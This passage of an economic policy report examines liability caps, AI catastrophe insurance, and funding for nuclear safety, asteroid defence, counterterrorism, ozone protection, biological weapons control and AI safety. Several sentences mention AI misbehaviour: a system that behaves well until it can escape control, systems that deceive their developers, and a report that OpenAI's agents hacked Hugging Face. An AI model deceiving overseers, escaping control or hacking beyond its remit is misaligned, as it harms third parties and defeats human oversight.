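Trout regards the scheme as a success. Insurers model accidents, inspect plants and rate their safety, which supplements the government regulator's work. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than a factor of ten, while plants have produced more electricity. Trout gives insurers a good deal of the credit, but the regulator also imposed strict and expensive safety rules, and the overall decline doesn't show how much each contributed.

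The less favourable view is that the cap is a subsidy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that capping liability does not limit the harm an accident could do. Suppose an accident would cause $500 billion of damage and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at each reactor each year. The pool would leave about $484 billion unpaid, which is an uncovered expected loss of $4.8 million per reactor each year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the figure is $480,000. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on the probability of an accident far worse than any the United States has had.

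The cap affects operators differently depending on their size. A company worth $5 billion could not have paid $16 billion, so the shared pool gives victims more than they could have recovered from it in court. A company worth $40 billion might have had to pay the full amount without the Act, so the Act reduces what it stands to lose, though it still risks losing its own reactor.

Both views can be right, because a law can change both how carefully companies operate and how much they build. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Supervision may have made each reactor safer while the cap led companies to build more of them.

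An AI pool similar to the nuclear one would have far fewer members. To match the nuclear pool, five AI companies would each have to promise more than $3 billion. The largest could afford that, but a fault in a technique they all used might make several liable at once.

### Insurance for AI in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published three optional exclusions for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the broadest one excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from coverage under general liability policies. Another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes only injuries and damage from a company's products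 or finished work.

These exclusions could spread quickly because the office's forms underlie about 82% of American property and liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some insurers have gone further, such as Berkley, which has introduced total AI exclusions in several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the companies with approval.

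Allen (2026) calls this "regulating by withdrawal" in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Allen's main concern is that businesses will be slower to adopt AI if they can't insure it. Allen recommends four policies, including a government backstop modelled on Price-Anderson and introduced in stages.

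The new exclusions are weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because insurers had mostly excluded those already. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The 2026 exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI and might be sued over a chatbot's mistake.

AI developers cannot buy enough insurance. EconoFact reports that OpenAI could not buy as much as its lawsuits might require, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). That settlement is tiny compared with the losses that could result from the disasters discussed in the AI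 safety debate.

Anthropic acknowledged the larger problem in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. The filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but it is consistent with the capacity figures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with a commercial interest in insuring AI, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. Even that moderate figure is five times the most cover Trout thinks one company can obtain.

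### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Trout wants governments to require companies that train the most capable AI models to insure against catastrophes. Trout works for AIUC and so has a stake in a larger insurance market, though the research predates the job and AIUC did not fund it.

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where companies would otherwise take too little care, and only if insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout sees little to gain from insuring frequent, minor accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because the company already has reason to avoid losing business. Insuring against rare disasters that hurt outsiders offers more to gain, because competition pushes companies to hurry, founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation.

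The design of the requirement matters a great deal. Trout compares two versions:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier companies |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes only |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for biological weapons, infrastructure failure and similar dangers |
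| Insuring through a subsidiary | Allowed | Banned |

Under the broad version, the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their parent companies. Other insurers would spread their attention across thousands of small risks and exclude catastrophic ones from coverage. Trout expects the broad version to do almost nothing for safety.

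Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide the cover the narrow version requires. Insurers who spoke to Trout suggested that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail above about $500 million.

Trout proposes that AI companies form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost each company $200 million a year, but a mutual would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from them. If the companies refused to cooperate, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

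Either arrangement would create a single specialised insurer, which Trout considers an advantage. When insurers compete, one that teaches its customers to be safer may lose them to a rival with a lower price. Evidence from Swiss housing insurance suggests that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But a monopoly could hold safety standards down if courts penalised only companies that fell below normal industry practice. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) had already recommended strict but limited liability for AI developers, based on the nuclear scheme.

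The premiums alone would do little to correct a judgment-proof company's incentives. In the earlier example, $2 billion of cover raises the share of the loss that the company has a financial reason to consider from 5% to 5.2%. Trout's case instead depends on what the insurer does to protect its $2 billion. If the same precautions prevent both a $2 billion accident and a $1 trillion one, the insurer will demand them in its own interest. But if the worst disasters have different causes, such as an AI system that behaves well until it can escape control, the insurer may prevent the smaller accidents without preventing the larger one.

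A mutual's independence is also doubtful. Its few members would all want low premiums and fast approval of new models, and a board that represents them may not resist, even if, as Trout argues, no single company would control it. Nuclear operators also want low costs, but a regulator can shut their plants.

### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurance will do much for AI safety, based on the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss how to expand that market, in the hope that insurers would work out which precautions were effective and reward companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but the security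 benefits mostly failed to appear.

Insurers had trouble measuring how secure each customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, from which they might learn that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security paid the same premium as before.

Insurers also had poor data. The law required companies to report thefts of personal information but few other attacks, and hackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who kept details of an attack out of written reports, so that victims could not use those details in court.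 This reduced insurers' costs but made it harder to learn how to prevent future attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to be worse for AI, because experts agree even less about which precautions work. Like cyber insurers, AI insurers would probably exclude catastrophes or strictly limit the cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and test their systems.

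Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they commonly require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour is cheap compared with testing a nuclear plant, so AI insurers might be able to measure their customers' safety from the start.

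Trout also notes that cyber insurers have mostly set their overall prices well. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya cyberattack, they paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected. But NotPetya cost about $10 billion worldwide, and insurers covered only about $3 billion of it. Trout accepts that exclusions and limits helped keep the business profitable. The record therefore shows that insurers can protect themselves from cyber catastrophes, but not that they can price them.

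Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that premiums may depend on little more than a company's size and activities. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that such premiums do nothing to encourage precautions. Trout answers that they still discourage dangerous activity, since a company that deploys AI twice as widely might pay twice as much. That helps if companies are deploying AI too quickly, but such premiums give them no reason to choose a safer system over a more dangerous one of the same size.

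### Does missing insurance cause low spending?

A homeowner without fire insurance bears the whole cost of a fire, and so has more reason to buy a smoke alarm than an insured neighbour. A lack of insurance therefore doesn't by itself make people careless. A company profits from carelessness when the losses fall on other people and courts cannot make it compensate them.

A company in that position has little reason to buy insurance, because it would be paying premiums for harm that it could otherwise ignore. The same incentive explains both the missing insurance and the low spending on safety. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California advisory group that insurance without legal liability will not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others. The history of factory accidents fits this view. In the 1910s, American laws made employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors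 and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

Liability for AI disasters is still weak in some places. California's 2025 law on frontier AI caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can also sue under ordinary law, but they may struggle to prove negligence.

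Limited insurance capacity removes a remedy for low spending on catastrophic risks, although it did not create the incentive to underspend. If a government made companies fully liable and required them to insure against the whole loss, the market could not sell them enough cover. Without an insurer, nobody outside the company has a financial reason to inspect it, although a regulator could do the inspections instead.

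A lack of insurance can make people safer. After 2001, some construction and aviation projects stalled because banks would not lend to anyone without terrorism cover. If customers and investors also insisted on cover for AI, the new exclusions would slow its use. Allen sees that as a drawback, but it would be a benefit wherever companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. A cheap government backstop would remove this restraint and leave taxpayers with much of the risk.

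Insurance would also solve only part of the public-goods problem. The Institute for Law & AI notes that liability alone cannot make companies pay for safety research that helps everyone. A mutual insurer might fund some of this research, at least where the results would reduce its own claims.

A government could charge for catastrophic risk without selling real insurance. Trout suggests that it collect premiums for disasters too large for private insurers and spend the money on safety. For extinction risk, the premiums would be a tax, since no one could file a claim afterward. The charge would not require insurance capacity, but the officials who set it would not lose their own money if they underestimated a company's risk.

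## Technologies where catastrophe prevention was well funded

Societies have spent heavily on preventing some disasters. American reactor operators pay for elaborate safety systems, NASA searches for dangerous asteroids on behalf of the whole world, and the United States spent more than $1 trillion on extra domestic security in the decade after September 2001. Nearly every country also gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases challenge the claim that societies systematically underfund such protection, though a large budget can still be too small or too large. Each case therefore has to be judged by what the next dollar would achieve.

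### Reactor safety and the price of a year of life

Commercial reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An operator that refuses to install required equipment has to shut down, so operators cannot free-ride. The commission spends roughly $900 million a year and recovers most of it through fees on the companies it regulates. After the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in Japan, American operators spent about $4 billion on portable pumps, generators and other precautions. Electricity customers ultimately pay much of these costs.

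Some analysts think regulators have demanded too much. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures by their net cost per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for health care and $56,000 for transport, compared with $2.8 million for the control of toxins, a category that includes radiation. Limits on radioactive emissions from uranium fuel facilities were among the most expensive measures, at $34 billion per life-year, according to Dini's 1998 trade column *Cost-effectiveness of Life-saving Interventions*.

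One explanation is that regulators pursue ever smaller risks. Suppose a pollutant would kill ten people, and a $1 million filter removes 90% of it, saving nine lives at about $110,000 each. A second filter removes 90% of what is left at a cost of $1.1 million per life saved, and a third costs $11 million per life. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge, called this the problem of "the last 10 percent" in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). His best-known example is a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its dirt on 70 days a year. Making it safe for 245 days would have cost $9.3 million, and no children played there. Baum, who reviewed the cost of saving lives for the nuclear regulator, also found that it varied widely and linked part of the variation to the escalating cost of making a place safe.

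In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission valued each person-rem of avoided radiation (a unit of dose added up over everyone exposed) at $2,000, based on a value of $3 million per life, which was ordinary for a federal agency. But the commission uses the $2,000 figure only for precautions that go beyond "adequate protection". It ignores cost when it considers a measure necessary for adequate protection.

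The list made by Tengs and colleagues is weak evidence of actual spending. Heinzerling (2002) points out in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that nine of the ten most expensive measures controlled toxins, and that regulators never put any of those nine, including the $34 billion radiation control, into effect. A follow-up study by Tengs and Graham claimed that moving money to cheaper measures could save another 60,200 American lives a year. It covered 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had carried out only 11. Some measures also appeared several times with different cost estimates, including controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which appeared five times.

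Heinzerling also objects to the 5% discount rate. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who would otherwise have lost 42 years of life, the last of those years counts as only an eighth of a year. Cancer usually strikes late, so discounting makes radiation controls look especially expensive. Dini reports that a Swedish study of 165 measures found costs similar to American ones overall but much lower for toxins, which suggests that controlling toxins is not inherently expensive.

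Given these objections, cost per life-year can't settle whether reactor safety was good value, particularly for accidents. A limit on routine emissions prevents a small, steady number of cancers, while a backup pump might prevent a meltdown, and most of the damage from a meltdown is not loss of life. Japan's government has put the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, very roughly $200 billion, mainly for compensation and cleanup, and has attributed almost no deaths to the radiation.

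Chernobyl and Fukushima are the two accidents of that scale in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. If a typical reactor has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion accident, a precaution that halves the chance is worth $10 million per reactor each year. If American reactors are ten times safer than that, the precaution is worth $1 million. A table of costs per life-year would count almost none of this benefit. Reactor operators may well have spent too much on reducing trace emissions and the right amount, or too little, on preventing meltdowns.

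### Asteroids, from $4 million to $300 million

When Posner published *Catastrophe* in 2004, NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids, which he thought was far too little. In a talk summarised in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), he blamed an "imagination cost", meaning that such hazards are too weird for most people to take seriously.

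The budget has since grown enormously. Figures from NASA (2025) separate the NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding near-Earth objects, from the rest of the agency's work on planetary defence:

| Fiscal year | All planetary defence | NEO Surveyor | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $296.7 million | $255.7 million | $41.0 million |
| 2026 (requested) | $304.2 million | $266.3 million | $37.9 million |
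| 2027 (planned) | $346.3 million | $305.5 million | $40.8 million |
| 2028 (planned) | $81.0 million | $37.1 million | $43.9 million |

The total is about 75 times the amount Posner complained about, or more than 40 times after inflation. Without the telescope, it is still about six times as much in real terms. Funding is planned to drop in 2028 because NASA will have finished paying to build the telescope, not because of neglect. Stopping a search also becomes easier to justify as the search succeeds. According to Dagle, in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut*, astronomers had located nearly all of the roughly 1,000 potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre across by 2010, although smaller ones could still devastate a region.

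Frightening events helped increase funding for asteroid detection, but slowly. In 1908 an asteroid exploded over Siberia with the force of a hydrogen bomb. Posner (2008) notes in *Public policy towards catastrophe* that it was only about 200 feet across and might have killed millions over a large city. Few people saw it, and no government began a search. In 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and four years later Congress told NASA to find 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids within a decade. The search budget was still only about $4 million in 2009. It reached about $20 million in 2012, when the government was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid, and $40 million in 2014, the year after a meteor injured some 1,500 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and appeared in many videos.

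In early 2025 another asteroid, 2024 YR4, briefly seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to* describes a congressional hearing on asteroid defence held after astronomers had ruled out an impact. The administration was proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47% but still requested $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). A congressional committee has since allotted it $283.7 million for 2027 "to keep its launch on schedule", according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). NASA could launch it as early as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025).

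The United States pays for most of this because asteroid defence is one of Barrett's best-effort goods, which one country can provide for everyone, and because waiting for others to pay would save it very little. At $300 million, asteroid defence costs less than a dollar per American. It also has supporters who gain something besides safety, including astronomers, aerospace companies and space enthusiasts. Kiraly's organisation, the Planetary Society, counted nearly 85,000 messages to Congress in its campaign for NASA science as a whole. Few public goods have such an enthusiastic lobby, but in 2022 NASA still proposed a cut to the telescope's budget that delayed its launch by about two years.

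### Counterterrorism after 2001

The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and changed American budgets within months. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the increase in domestic security spending totaled more than $1 trillion over the decade, including about $75 billion in 2009. These figures include spending by states and companies and some of the cost of passengers' delays, but not the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Most of the money came from taxpayers.

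Mueller and Stewart then asked how much terrorism the extra $75 billion a year would have to prevent to break even. They assumed, generously in their view, that it lowers the risk of a successful attack by 45 percentage points. If each attack would do $100 million of damage, as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 might have done, the spending breaks even only if 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, would otherwise succeed.

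The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack:

| Damage from one attack | Attacks needed to break even, without the extra security |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion (about the scale of September 2001) | 5 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb in a major city) | 1 every 30 years |

Critics of the estimate focus on the last row. If the money mainly protects against nuclear or biological terrorism, car bombs are the wrong measure of its value, and a 3% yearly chance of a nuclear or biological attack would justify the spending. But that probability seems much too high unless terrorists are far more capable than their record suggests. The extra money would also have to cut the nuclear risk nearly in half, and much of it went to guarding airports and buildings, which would do little to stop a bomb in a shipping container.

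Another criticism is that a security service cannot count the plots it deterred. Security can also save lives by reassuring travellers, even if it stops no terrorists. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,600 additional Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove instead of flying. Mueller and Stewart reply that airport queues also lead travellers to drive.

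Their work on aviation is harder to dispute because it compares measures against the same threat. They estimated that strengthened cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and air marshals about $180 million. If saving a life is valued at $10 million, the doors cost far less than they are worth and the marshals cost 18 times too much. The doors would still be worth the money, and the marshals would not, even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of five.

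At least some counterterrorism programmes therefore appear to be overfunded, which the usual four reasons for underfunding don't explain. Two of those reasons barely apply to terrorism. The United States bears most of the loss from an attack on its own territory, so it has little to gain by waiting for other countries to act. Voters who have already seen one attack may punish a president at the next election for failing to stop another. As Parson noted, dread of a risk can also push spending up.

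### Why the Montreal Protocol attracted payers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has since joined, committed its members to cutting production, and later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

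Ozone protection depends on total effort, so economists would expect free riding. But the benefits were so large relative to the costs that free riding hardly mattered to the biggest producer. In 1988 the EPA estimated the effects on the United States through 2165, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer:

| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
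| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

The estimated benefits to the United States of acting alone were 65 times the cost. Estimates that reach so far into the future are uncertain, but the United States would still have had good reason to act alone if the benefits had been ten times smaller.

The treaty gave other countries an incentive to join by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members, which would lose suppliers and customers. In 1990 the members also agreed to a fund that pays poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion, much less than the EPA's estimate of the benefits to the United States alone.

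Industry had less to lose than it first claimed. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and had the laboratories to develop replacements. Customers would keep buying CFCs, which were cheaper, unless a ban created a market for the replacements. In 1986 the company endorsed international limits. Governments then used ordinary regulation to make manufacturers and their customers pay for most of the change, so they didn't need a large public budget.

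### The small budget of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons and has 189 member states. Its annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to the introductory booklet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). That averages about $11,000 per member. No international organisation carries out the treaty. The BWC Implementation Support Unit in Geneva arranges meetings and collects countries' reports, and its staff has only recently grown from three to four, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

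By comparison, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty on chemical weapons, has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, more than 40 times as much (OPCW 2025). It spends €33.2 million of this on verification and plans 210 inspections of industrial sites.

Free riding explains a little of the difference. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* (2017) describes how members' unpaid dues threatened to close the then three-person support unit. A reserve fund has eased the problem since 2018 but not solved it. But most members owe so little that forgetfulness and slow bureaucracies seem likelier causes than a wish to save money.

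Disagreement about what the money would buy explains more. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. A brewery and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. In December 2024 American diplomats proposed an organisation that would cost about half as much as the OPCW and make compulsory visits to high-security laboratories. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024) reports that Sweden preferred a small organisation for the convention, which it compared to a Fiat Uno rather than a school bus. If members shared the cost on the United Nations scale, the United States would pay around €9 million a year, a trivial sum for a country that spends billions on biodefence.

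Members have to agree by consensus, so one objection can block any of this. At their December 2025 meeting, which was scheduled for three days but ended on the first, they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

The convention's budget is also an incomplete measure of the effort against biological weapons. The European Union has given more than €14 million in voluntary support since 2006, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and countries fund their own defences. Toby Ord has pointed out that the convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, but this comparison doesn't show what another million dollars would achieve. CBW Events (2026) notes that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, despite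 the treaty's weakness. Still, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A few more staff could hardly have stopped it, but inspectors with real powers might have made it harder to hide.

### What separates the cases

Four features might explain why some kinds of protection found payers:

| Case | Vivid precedent | Authority that can make the operator pay | One actor able to do the job alone | Cheap substitutes |
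|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor safety | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Yes | Yes, for reactors at home | Partly (other power stations) |
| Asteroid search | Jupiter in 1994, Chelyabinsk in 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| US security after 2001 | September 2001 | Partly (airlines) | Mostly | No |
| Ozone layer | The Antarctic ozone hole | Yes, within each country | No, but acting alone still paid | Yes |
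| Chemical weapons treaty | Gas attacks in several wars | Partly (plants must admit inspectors) | No | No |
| Biological weapons treaty | Anthrax letters in 2001 | No | No | No |

The two middle columns look most important. If a regulator can close a plant, the plant's operator can't choose to wait for others to pay. A country that can do all the prevention work itself, and gains enough from doing it, doesn't need anyone else to pay. At least one of these conditions holds, fully or nearly, in each of the first four cases, but neither holds for biological weapons.

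Past disasters are a less reliable guide to funding. The United States was licensing reactors two decades before the accident at Three Mile Island. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Asteroid spending stayed low for 15 years after a comet hit Jupiter, and American pandemic budgets fell even after Covid-19. A disaster seems to increase funding most when a government already has an agency that can spend the money and a plan that voters can recognise as a response.

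Even a favourable set of features does not guarantee that prevention will be well funded. The federal government could have finished the New Orleans levees on its own before Hurricane Katrina. Its Army Corps of Engineers had estimated the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.33%, which Posner notes is almost 10% over 30 years.

One good counterexample would refute the claim that societies *always* underfund protection against catastrophe, and the ozone layer comes close to being one. A few successes can't refute the weaker claim that societies *systematically* underfund it, meaning that they usually do. Anyone who looks for dangers that received money will find some, just as Posner found neglected ones by looking for neglect. Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features, which can combine in 16 ways even if each is simply present or absent. Most of the money in the table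 followed decisions made in the United States, so that country's wealth and politics may explain part of the pattern.

A fair test would have someone list dangers without knowing their budgets, then estimate what an extra dollar would achieve against each. The list would still leave out dangers nobody has imagined, which have no budget at all. The test would also need to assess individual safeguards against each danger, since a government can spend too much on air marshals and too little on cockpit doors in the same year.

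## What is spent on AI safety and who pays

Spending on AI safety is harder to add up than spending on planetary defence, for which NASA publishes a single budget. The money comes from charities, companies and governments, which define safety differently and often report promises instead of payments. Philanthropic funding is the easiest to track. Four large grantmakers put a little under $500 million into the field in 2025 and could commit about $1.5 billion in 2026. Those sums exclude AI companies' own research and nearly all government spending.

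### How the definition changes the answer

In the narrowest sense, AI safety spending pays for research on preventing catastrophe, such as how to control a system that deceives its developers. A wider definition adds all *alignment training*, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Much of this training also improves the product, since customers prefer a chatbot that follows instructions. The widest definition adds content moderation, which blocks harmful requests and answers, and security against hackers.

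Suppose an AI company spends $200 million a year on research into preventing catastrophe, $800 million on other alignment training, and $1.5 billion on security and content moderation. Its research budget is $10 billion, and it spends another $50 billion building data centres.

| What counts as safety | Total | Compared with research | Compared with data-centre construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on preventing catastrophe | $200 million | 2% | 0.4% |
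| All alignment training as well | $1 billion | 10% | 2% |
| Security and content moderation as well | $2.5 billion | 25% | 5% |

One company's safety spending in one year can come out as anything from 0.4% to 25%, depending on what is counted and what it is compared with. Neither comparison is quite fair. The 25% figure includes content moderation, which is mostly not research, so it isn't a true share of the research budget. The 0.4% figure compares safety spending with a total that includes data centres, which last for years and mainly serve customers. However, safety researchers use some of the data centres' computing power, which a count of salaries and grants would miss.

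The amount OpenAI has promised for AI safety depends heavily on whether cyberdefence counts as safety. In February 2026 the company promised $7.5 million for independent research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to Business Today (2026). In September it promised $1 billion to help people who defend essential services against cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Including cyberdefence makes the total more than 130 times as large. Part of the $1 billion is subsidised access to OpenAI's own products, which may cost the company much less to provide than customers would normally pay.

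### Coefficient Giving and other grantmakers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these figures:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
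|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast) | Over $150 million (by about early September) |

Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people to work on the problem. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the first category, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the forecast is right, its commitments to AI safety will have grown sixfold in two years.

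AI safety also makes up a growing share of the organisation's giving. Coefficient Giving gave just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, so AI safety received about a third. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, which would raise AI safety's share to about half.

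Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The funder's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Redwood was one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years. A strict definition of safety research might exclude Epoch, because companies and investors also use its data.

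Commitments exceed annual spending when grants cover several years. The Redwood grant comes to about $35 million a year and the Epoch grant to about $23 million. If every grant made in 2026 lasted two years, $1 billion of commitments would pay for only $500 million of work a year. Some of the recent growth in commitments may therefore be money for later years, and the work under way has probably grown more slowly.

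Three other grantmakers also give substantial amounts. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice what it directed in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, and the welfare of those systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer.

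| Grantmaker | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Estimate from the first half of the year |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | $100 million | Its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20 million to $40 million | Its stated plan |

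The Longview estimate is the least certain. The running total on its website rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June 2026, and the estimate is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. Grantmakers sometimes fund projects through one another, so the table's total may count some money twice. It also leaves out many smaller funders.

Even with these uncertainties, funding from grantmakers has clearly grown quickly, roughly tripling in a year. The 2026 total would be only about 1.5% of the $100 billion a year that Jones thought easy to justify.

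### A shortage of people to give the money away

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people in the world decided where these grants went. If they had to distribute $1.5 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $25 million to $50 million.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Quick decisions help if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, but they leave less time to judge whether a project is good.

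Coefficient Giving also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. This shortage limits the field's *absorptive capacity*, meaning how much more money it can use well before people, projects or institutions run short. Coefficient Giving has an interest in attracting recruits, but its spending supports the claim. It has launched a programme to find founders for new organisations, which would be unnecessary if enough good applicants were already waiting for money. It still turns down many proposals it considers good so that it can concentrate on the most important ones.

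### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owned about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned.

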